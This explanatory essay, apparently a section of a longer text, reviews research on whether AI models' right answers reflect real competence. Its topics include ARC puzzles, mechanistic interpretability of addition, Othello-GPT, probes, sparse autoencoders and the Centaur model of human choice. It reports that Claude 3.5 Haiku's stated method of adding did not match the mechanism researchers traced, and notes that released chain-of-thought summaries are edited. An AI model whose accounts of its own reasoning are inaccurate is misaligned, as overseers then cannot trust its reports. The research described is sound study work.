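In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 did very well on these puzzles in 2024, and many people took its score as a sign of humanlike abstract reasoning.

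Beger, Yi and colleagues tested this conclusion in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 tasks about ideas such as "inside and outside", and asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule as well as produce the grid. The models received each grid as digits that stood for colours. With medium effort and no extra tools, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, while people who saw the grids as pictures got 73%.

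The team then judged each stated rule. One task was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fit all the examples and happened to give the right answer, but it had nothing to do with the middle, and it used the order of digits that only stood for colours. The team called such rules unintended.

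When they could use programming tools, o3 and Gemini gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of their correct grids. Claude did so for about 19%, and people for about 7%. The human figure is uncertain because the team couldn't classify the rules people gave for about another 19% of correct grids. If all of those rules had been unintended, the human share would have been about 26%, nearly the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be smaller than reported. People might also have used more unintended rules if they had seen digits instead of pictures.

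A stated rule is only text, so it might not describe how the model produced the grid. The team found that the grid followed the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, including cases where the grid was wrong. A wrong grid that matches an odd rule is fairly good evidence that the model used the rule, for the same reason that Hans's 14 taps were evidence. But a model could produce a grid in some other way and then write a rule to fit it.

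Scoring only the answers could also underrate the models. When the team showed them pictures, o3 got 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks. Gemini got 5.8% of the grids right and stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the tasks. The models often misjudged the size of the grid in the picture, so they could recognise a rule and still fail to draw the result.

A later study, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), made it harder to succeed with a rule that works by luck. It used 1,600 newly generated tasks and tested each rule on ten grids. The best openly available model tested got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the tasks. Some of this gap could come from slips, since a model that has the right rule and draws 90% of its grids correctly will get all ten right only about 35% of the time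 (0.9¹⁰).

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. Tasks that involved the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, produced similar activity even when the rules were quite different. The models therefore seem to represent more than each puzzle's surface details, but similar activity does not show that they use these representations to find the answer.

### Gold medals and written steps

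While researchers argued about puzzles and mazes, the models solved much harder problems. In 2025, reasoning models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine reported that in May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in a single attempt.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems on which the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that Epoch AI, which runs it, declared it saturated in September 2026. That month, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that the model scored 62.7% on the foundation's newest puzzles with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing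 the model's context. As with the Tower of Hanoi, the result depended heavily on the set-up around the model.

A great deal of evidence counts against the claim that these systems cannot solve hard problems. Apple's results cover a few models available in early 2025, and Kambhampati himself accepts that the models do remarkable things.

But these results don't show that the written steps describe the process that produced the answer. A model could win a gold medal whether its written steps accurately record its reasoning or only help it retrieve the right ideas.

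A proof differs from a chain of thought because a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. In most other work people have no such check, so it matters more whether the model's stated reasons are its real ones. Mitchell wants models to reach the right answers for the right reasons so that people can trust them outside mathematics and programming.

For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary of the model's chain of thought that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that there was no mystery about the proof, since OpenAI had released the chain of thought and anyone could look at it. But readers who look in such a summary for signs of how the model thinks are reading edited text. OpenAI has not published the raw chains of its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted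 the same policy.

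## Right answers and what produces them: addition and Othello

A model's explanation of how it works can be wrong, so some researchers examine the network instead. As a network processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers (its internal activity) and passes them to the next layer. Researchers can record these numbers, look for patterns in them, and change them partway through a calculation. They have learned most from tasks where they know what a correct method would look like, such as sums and board games.

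### Adding on a clock

Ten o'clock plus five hours is three o'clock, because a clock starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a small network that learned addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 20 is 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

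The network soon got all the training sums right and most of the unseen sums wrong, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. The scores showed that the network had learned something general, but not what it was.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the network's weights, or parameters. The network represents each number as an angle on several circles, like the position of a clock hand. On a circle with speed k, adding 1 turns the hand by k/113 of a full turn, so the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network represents this angle by its cosine and sine, which rise and fall in waves as a increases. It mainly uses five speeds: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

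To add a and b, the network has to add their angles, which it does with a standard identity and a similar one for the sine:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every candidate answer c a score on each circle:

score = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo 113. The network adds up the scores from all the circles and picks the candidate with the highest total.

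Take 100 + 20 on the circle with speed 14. The number 100 has an angle of about 140°, and 20 has one of about 172°. The identity gives (−0.768 × −0.990) − (0.640 × 0.139), or about 0.67, which is the cosine of 312°, the sum of the two angles. The number 7 is also at 312°, so it scores 1. But 15 is only 3° away and scores 0.998, so the network needs the other circles to tell them apart:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
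|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The real network gives some circles more weight than others, but the principle is the same.

To test whether the network used its wave patterns or merely contained them, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its output. When they removed any one of the five speeds, its errors increased sharply. When they removed everything except those five, its error measure fell by 70%. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with values from simple wave formulas, and accuracy did not change. Few explanations of a network are this complete, but this one took a lot of manual work on a tiny network that did only one task.

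The researchers also found that the wave method developed between rounds 1,400 and 9,400, while the network still performed poorly on unseen sums. Its scores improved only afterwards, when it lost its memorised answers. Someone judging the network by its answers at round 9,000 would have said that it had only memorised, although it had already developed most of a general method.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same method in a network that produces its answers as images. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned qualitatively different mechanisms for this same task. A perfect score on modular addition therefore doesn't show that a network uses waves in this way.

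### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, is far too large for anyone to work through its weights by hand. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues built a more readable network that imitates part of Haiku's activity. This network uses 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, then trace how features affect each other and the answer.

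Lindsey and colleagues found two paths for 36 + 59. One estimated the size of the answer, adding a number near 36 to one near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which led to a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95. The researchers compare the last-digit step to looking up a memorised table of one-digit sums, as many people do.

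They then asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same features as before. The explanation was partly right, since the model does look up 6 + 9, but carrying the 1 is the school method, not the one they had traced. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Such training would not force the model's explanation to match how it adds.

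The model uses the two-path method even where nobody has written a sum. The feature for 6 + 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995.

Lindsey and colleagues ran this citation through Haiku itself but replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is what should happen if the feature supplies the last digit, because 9 + 9 is 18. If the change had only made the last digit random, an 8 would have come up about one time in ten.

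The study is weaker as a complete account of how Haiku adds. The researchers say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. The readable network also only approximates Haiku, so it may have missed other paths Haiku uses to add.

### Heuristics or a helix

Two studies of other language models appear to disagree about how the models add. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that they use a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each respond to a simple property of the result, such as falling in a certain range or having certain digits, and make answers with that property more likely. Together they usually produce the right number, though no single neuron can do the sum.

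*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three models represent numbers on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and add them with a version of the clock method. A number's position along the spring represents its size, while its position around the coil repeats at regular intervals, the way last digits repeat as you count.

The two descriptions are largely compatible. A neuron that responds to a certain stretch of the spring would look like a heuristic for a range of results, and one that responds to a certain position around the coil would look like a heuristic for the last digit. Haiku's two paths would fit either description.

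The studies do conflict over whether a single procedure computes the sum. The trigonometric account has good evidence about the shape of the model's activity, since at some layers a helix formula with 9 parameters fits that activity better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions. But a collection of memorised digit sums could also produce a result that lies on the helix, so the result's shape is limited evidence about how the model computed it. Nanda and colleagues had a stronger case because they found the products of sines and cosines in their network's neurons.

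Researchers could test this by moving one number three steps along its helix and checking whether the answer rises by 3 whatever the other number is. It should do so for every pair if the model uses a general procedure, but not for some pairs if it uses a bag of heuristics. The result would hold only for the model they tested, since small networks are known to add in different ways.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

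In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player has to know the current colour of the discs to know which moves are legal, and some discs may have changed colour several times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million randomly generated Othello games, each written as a list of the squares where players placed discs. The model, Othello-GPT, never saw a board or the rules. In new games, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

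It could not have done this by memorising whole games. The researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it, and the error rate was still only 0.02%. But the model might have learned a huge number of correlations between moves without keeping track of the board.

To look for a board, Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. Here a probe had to say whether each square was empty, black or white. One type was linear, which means it could only add up the numbers in the activity with different weights. The other had two layers and could combine them in more complicated ways. This is how many squares they misread at the seventh of the model's eight layers:

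| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.7% | 26.2% |
| Trained on expert games | 23.8% | 11.4% |
| Trained on random games | 22.2% | 1.7% |

The comparison with an untrained network matters because even random weights pass on some information about the moves, and a powerful probe might compute the board from that by itself. The two-layer probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network, so training must have made the board much easier to read.

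The probe did not show that the network used the board, just as an agent's informative messages don't show that its partner uses them. To test whether it did, Li and colleagues changed the network's activity until the probe's output for one square changed. They then let the network continue and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. They had to repeat the edit at several layers because the network partly restored the old board from activity they had not changed.

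The researchers counted an error for each predicted move that was illegal on the edited board and each legal move the network missed. In 1,000 positions that could arise in a real game, the network averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without their intervention. Another 1,000 positions were a harder test, because no legal sequence of moves could produce them and so no game in training could have contained them. The average there was 0.06 errors, against 2.59 without the intervention. The researchers had predicted particular answers that were wrong for the original question and got them, as Pfungst did when he stayed bent until the horse's 20th tap.

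Anyone who had dismissed Othello-GPT as a collection of surface statistics would have been wrong about how it chose its moves. Li and colleagues made a smaller mistake when they took the poor results of their linear probes to mean that the network did not store the board in a simple form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that it did, using linear probes trained to report whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. The earlier probes had failed because Li and colleagues had trained them to report whether each disc was black or white.

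### Orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler showed that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

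A language-model network with 109 million parameters learned from 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in new data and held for solar systems that were not in its training data. Levine had argued that a network trained on astronomical tables would not carry over to other planetary systems. This one did, but it was trained on many systems rather than one set of tables.

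The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, the force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, the network predicted the others badly. After more training on 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't even include the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

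Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb rather than a single law. Its near-perfect orbits could not show which it had learned, because ellipses and Newton's force predict almost the same positions. The test with forces can tell them apart, but the comparison may have been somewhat unfair. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, although the force on it does. The network was given only positions, so it had little information about the planet's mass, which the comparison model received directly. This might explain part of the failure across thousands of systems, but it explains less well the failure in our own solar system, where the network had only a few planets' masses to learn.

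In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the network's design. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network started training with no indication that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found only a rough map of space inside it. Without accurate distances, the network would struggle to calculate a force that depends on distance.

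The researchers gave their own networks continuous coordinates and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. These networks fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. They report that when they also limited a network to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newton's forces.

So the original failure does not show that networks trained on prediction can never learn a physical law. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they wanted. In Newton's theory, a planet's next position depends only on its current position and motion, and restricting the network to recent positions builds in part of that idea. Someone looking for an unknown law would not know which restriction to impose. Finding forces inside a network also does not test whether it applies them to a new task.

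Vafa and colleagues gave networks trained on Othello a similar test, adapting them to new tasks that depended on the board. The networks did not consistently treat identical boards alike and different boards differently. They tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This is compatible with the editing experiment, because a network can use an inner board to choose moves without using it for anything else. The two experiments also used different networks. The top choices of Vafa's networks were legal only about 90% of the time according to one passage of the paper, but nearly 100% according to another.

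### Checking the probes

A probe is itself a small trained model, so it can succeed by learning the task on its own. A probe trained to identify parts of speech, for example, might memorise that "walk" is usually a verb. Its high score would then show only that the network's activity reveals which word the network is processing.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and train a second probe of the same kind to predict these labels. Since the labels mean nothing, the second probe can only learn them by memorising. The measure of interest is the difference:

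selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels

If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels, its selectivity is only 2 points, and the 97% is poor evidence about the network. A probe that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26 points and is much better evidence. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than more complicated probes that were about as accurate on parts of speech.

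The check is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats high selectivity as a sign that the network's activity contains the property. But low selectivity can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.48% on random labels, only about 20 points less than on real ones. This made it look like the least selective method, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. Random labels are still partly related to the network's activity, because they depend on the word and the activity contains information about the word.

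Researchers can design a better control by working out which shortcut their probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether activity copied from one point in a chain of thought will help a model answer directly. Copies from early points helped more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how far along the chain a copy came from. The researchers therefore trained comparison probes on labels shuffled among copies from the same point, which kept that shortcut but removed everything else a probe could learn from. All 50 main probes beat the comparison probes, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

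### Readable features in random networks

With a probe, researchers choose in advance what to look for. They can also use a sparse autoencoder, which learns to represent a network's activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. A language model can then describe each feature based on the texts that activate it, and researchers can measure how interpretable the feature is by testing how well a model recognises new examples from the description. The Haiku study used a tool related to the sparse autoencoder.

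Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters after replacing the weights with random numbers, so that nothing the models had learned remained. In many settings, the features they found in these models were about as interpretable as those in the trained models. When they fed a trained model random noise instead of words, the score was close to chance. So the measure can detect a complete lack of structure, but often cannot distinguish what a network has learned from what was already in the text.

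The reason may be that most words and topics appear in only a small share of texts, and a random network may preserve enough of this pattern for the tool to find. A researcher who sees a neatly labelled feature and concludes that the network learned the concept is making a cargo-cult inference.

Trained and random networks did differ in other ways. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, at every layer. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. The interpretability scores also separated trained from random networks better when the models were small, and other researchers have found a clear difference in networks that learned chess. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained networks with random ones and measuring how abstract the features are.

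*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of sparse autoencoder on artificial activity made from 3,200 known features, some common and others rare. All four reproduced the activity fairly well, accounting for 71% of its variation. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%.

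They also ran the tools on real language models, but kept important parts of each tool at or near their random starting values:

| Measure | Fully trained tool | Tool with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Features' interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most worrying, because people usually answer doubts about readable features by pointing to successful edits. In one version, however, the features' directions could move some distance from their random starting values, which leaves room for real learning. The comparison shows that these scores are not enough to validate a set of features, but it doesn't show that the features are meaningless.

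This affects how much to trust the Haiku study. A label such as "the sum is near 92" is the researchers' interpretation of when a feature is active, and readable labels are easy to produce. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions guarantee some of the effects they see inside the model, so they give most weight to changes in its final output, such as the change from 1995 to 1998. The researchers could work out the new digit from the feature's label, and if the label had been wrong, the model would probably have produced some other year. One example cannot confirm the labels of 30 million features, but similar swaps could test more of them.

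The tools can also miss structure. After researchers explained modular addition, they looked for waves in networks that had learned multiplication modulo a prime number. They found a mixture of nearly all speeds, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they used a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the version suited to multiplication, the pattern becomes simple, because the network turns multiplication into addition.

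It does this with powers. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The network only has to add the exponents 2 and 3, and it can do that on a clock. This is almost the same method as before, but a researcher who had stopped at the messy pattern would have concluded that the network had no tidy method.

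## Centaur: a model that predicts human choices

We know the rules of addition and Othello, but not the method people use to make decisions. Psychologists mostly study parts of that method, such as how people learn from rewards or compare lotteries. In July 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues presented Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Centaur is a language model that predicts what people will choose in a wide range of psychological experiments, and they offered it as a step towards a single theory of the human mind.

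### Ten million choices

The team started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They collected the results of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people had made 10,681,650 choices, and rewrote them as text in a dataset they called Psych-101. A typical session begins with the instructions, followed by a line for each choice and its result. The team left Llama's own parameters unchanged, added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total, and trained these to predict only the participants' choices.

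The researchers measured the fit by taking the negative logarithm of the probability Centaur gave to each choice a participant made. If Centaur gave 80% to the button the person pressed, the score is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, and if it gave 20%, the score is about 1.61. Lower scores are better, and giving each of two buttons 50% always scores about 0.69.

They trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They then tested it on experiments not in Psych-101. They compared it with the original Llama and 14 existing models, mostly from psychology, each built for particular kinds of task.

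| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, average | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A model that assigned a probability of 64% to every choice people made would score about 0.44, and one that assigned 57% would score about 0.56. With new participants, Centaur predicted choices better than the psychological models in all but one experiment.

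Centaur had some advantages in the comparison. Each psychological model used a single set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could pick up a person's habits from their earlier choices. In the three-option game, the psychological model used parameters fitted to a two-option game, and its score of 0.98 is not far from the 1.10 that guessing would give.

The two-step task was the familiar task that was given a new story. In the usual version, a player picks one of two spaceships, lands on a planet and asks one of two aliens there for treasure. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other. Suppose a player takes ship A, lands on the planet it rarely visits and finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever worked will take A again, but one who thinks about the routes will switch to ship B, which goes to that planet more often. Psych-101 contained the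 spaceship version, and the new version used magic carpets instead.

Musslick (2025) points out that a model can predict a person's next choice well and still fail to behave like a person throughout an experiment, because each prediction starts from a record of what the person really did. Binz and colleagues therefore also let Centaur play alone in some experiments, feeding its own choices back to it. In a game with two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people. In the two-step task, some of its runs looked like a player repeating what worked, some like a player planning, and some like a mixture, as people's do.

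The team also used Centaur's internal activity to predict activity in each brain region of 94 people who were scanned while doing the two-step task. These predictions were consistently better than ones based on Llama's activity. In a second set of scans, from five people reading sentences, the correlation with brain activity was only 0.007 higher for Centaur than for Llama, and the difference was not statistically significant in any single layer.

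Binz and colleagues conclude that researchers can discover models that "capture human behaviour across a wide range of domains" and use them to develop theories. They also say that training on human choices aligned the model's internal activity more closely with brain activity. They write that the next step is to "translate this domain-general computational model into a unified theory of human cognition". Binz said in BBC Science Focus' *This ‘digital brain’ could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments* that he hoped such models would later teach researchers something about the mind.

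### Removing the task

Critics soon asked how much Centaur's predictions depended on the tasks. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu tested it with parts of the text removed. It still beat the psychological models when the text described no task, but it did poorly in other tasks when the record of earlier choices was missing. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices.

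Such patterns can improve a model's score a lot. If people in a game with two buttons press the same button as last time in 75% of rounds, a program that used only this pattern would score −(0.75 × ln 0.75 + 0.25 × ln 0.25), or about 0.56, which equals the psychological models' average across Psych-101. The pattern is a real fact about people, but it doesn't show how they weigh rewards or risks, which is what many of these experiments were meant to study.

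Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further and gave Centaur false instructions. They used the four tasks on which it had done best. In one, participants learn which trees grow well in two gardens, pressing one key to plant a tree and another to reject it. The researchers tried three changes:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each round.
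- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text said.
- They removed everything except the participant's choices.

After either of the first two changes, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychological models on all four tasks. With only the choices left, it outperformed them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

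The order to output J is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Centaur was trained to predict what participants did, and the text after the order showed participants pressing other keys too. A human reader who had watched someone ignore an order 20 times would also stop expecting them to obey it. A fairer test would let Centaur make all the choices itself after reading the order, so that no record of participants' choices contradicted it. The test with only the choices is more convincing, because its text contained no information about trees or points.

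Centaur's predictions also got significantly worse after every change, so it was making some use of the missing text. The researchers measured how well it predicted people's choices, whether or not those choices were correct. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives a simpler account, in which Centaur was told "Please choose option A" and kept choosing the correct answers.

Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that four tasks were too few to refute the wider project, but that the results shifted the burden of proof to its supporters. The Centaur team had not responded to Live Science's questions by publication. Their original paper contains a partial answer, since a model that had only memorised the training participants would not predict new people so well. The model could still be using a shortcut, though, because people who tend to repeat a choice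 may do so whether the story is about spaceships or magic carpets.

### More digits than a person can remember

Other critics tested whether Centaur had human limits. Jeffery Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from a person's, according to the university's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Science (2025) reports that critics noted that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and gave superhuman reaction times.

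This is compatible with Centaur's good scores. Most people can repeat a list of about seven digits, and Psych-101 includes an experiment that tests this kind of recall. Centaur predicted the participants' answers better than a psychological model did, but it could do that by learning the mistakes people usually make on lists of the lengths in the data. A language model can look back at any part of its text, so nothing in its design would stop it from recalling a much longer list. Centaur may still be useful for predicting the results of another ordinary memory experiment, but it would reveal little about why people forget, because it lacks the limit that makes them forget.

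### Prediction and explanation

*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that psychologists might learn nothing even from a model with human limits, because a model can predict behavior without explaining it. Similarly, someone can predict the tides from a table of past tides without knowing about the moon.

Binz and colleagues had tried to show how a prediction could lead to an explanation. They took an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated positive or negative by four experts of different reliability, and asked DeepSeek's R1 to describe how people chose. R1 suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this into a formula, which fitted the choices better than the three formulas in the original study but much worse than Centaur. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur scored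 72.5, where lower is better.

The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In these choices, people preferred a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So they replaced the strict rule with a mixture of counting the ratings and trusting the best experts. The new formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and a person can understand it.

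This is a good answer to the charge that Centaur is useless for explanation, although it covers only one experiment. The researchers used Centaur to find which choices their formula should have been able to predict, but the explanation did not come from Centaur.

Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two rules of thumb instead of weighing all the experts together, but the new formula can't show which they do. In the formula, counting gives the four experts weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and trusting the best gives them 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. An equal mixture of the two gives them 1, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56. Someone who weighed all four experts in a single step, with these mixed weights, would make exactly the same choices. The result therefore counts only against the particular weights in the original study.

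*Centaur: A model without a theory* criticizes the model but calls its training data, Psych-101, a useful resource. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters that learned from Psych-101 in the same way as Centaur. The neuroscientist Katherine Storrs said in Science's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* that the Centaur paper made some unjustified sweeping claims but that the work might pay off in the long run.

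### The ascription fallacy

Psychologists explain people's choices in the two-step task by saying that they update the value of each option after every result and sometimes plan ahead. Similar choices by an AI system don't justify the same explanation, because many different internal processes can produce them. Building on earlier work by Capraro and others, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call this mistake the ascription fallacy. LAPITHS is their framework for judging whether such explanations are justified, and they use it to examine Centaur in three ways.

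They first tested whether other language models could match Centaur's fit without training on Psych-101. They gave five general models, including Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.1, a file about the rewards in the two-step task and compared the models' answers with 300 human decisions. The five models scored between 0.54 and 0.58. On the magic-carpet version, Centaur had scored 0.51 and the psychological model 0.61.

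However, the file listed what every alien would give in the current round, and the instructions told the models to use that information. The human participants had to choose without it. When the researchers removed the current rewards, two of the models scored 0.67 and 0.69, which is close to guessing. The researchers also had to estimate the models' probabilities by asking for each answer 150 times, and they warn against a strict comparison with Centaur.

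So the test does not show that an ordinary language model can match Centaur under the same conditions, but it does illustrate the fallacy. Systems that could look up the treasure's location scored nearly as well as Centaur, and nobody would explain their choices with a theory of how people learn which aliens to trust.

For their second test, which used the brain scans, they asked three of the general models to estimate the activity in 14 brain regions for each decision. The average correlation with real scans was 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1. Da Pelo and colleagues give Centaur's best figure as about 0.37, but the two measures are not comparable. The models had been given an example of typical activity, and if some regions are nearly always more active than others, a model could score well by repeating that example. The researchers acknowledge that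 this may explain part of the result. The test shows that a high correlation can be easy to get by their method, but it is much weaker evidence about the method used for Centaur, which predicted how each region's activity changed from one moment to the next.

They scored Centaur against four requirements from theories of how people do the task. They judged that it keeps information in memory but lacks a human memory limit, does not update itself after each result, and does not plan by combining the routes with the value of each planet. They combined this assessment with scores for its range of abilities and its fit to human choices, which gave Centaur 0.42 out of 1 for "cognitive plausibility". When they varied the scoring weights by 30%, the total stayed between 0.32 and 0.51.

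The missing memory limit is a clear difference from people. The conclusion that Centaur doesn't plan is less secure, because the researchers based it on the network's general design and did not examine its activity. Nobody designed Othello-GPT to represent a board either, and researchers had to edit its activity to show that it used one. Someone would need to look for planning in Centaur in a similar way before concluding that it doesn't plan.

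In their stated conclusions, Binz and colleagues don't claim that Centaur chooses the way people do. The criticism that this ability is wrongly ascribed to the model applies more directly to readers who infer it from a good fit or from the phrase "foundation model of human cognition".

### Counting shared errors

Da Pelo and colleagues also ask whether a system makes the same kinds of error as people, but they record only yes or no. A finer measure is error consistency, which compares two systems question by question. It uses a statistic called kappa:

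kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. The expected agreement is how often this would happen if their errors were unrelated. Suppose each system gets 80 of 100 questions right:

| | Unrelated errors | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Only one right | 32 | 16 |

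The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the observed agreement is 0.84. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Kappa would be 0 if the errors overlapped only by chance and 1 if both systems failed on exactly the same 20 questions. Both systems would be 80% accurate in all three cases, so accuracy alone would not show how much their errors overlap.

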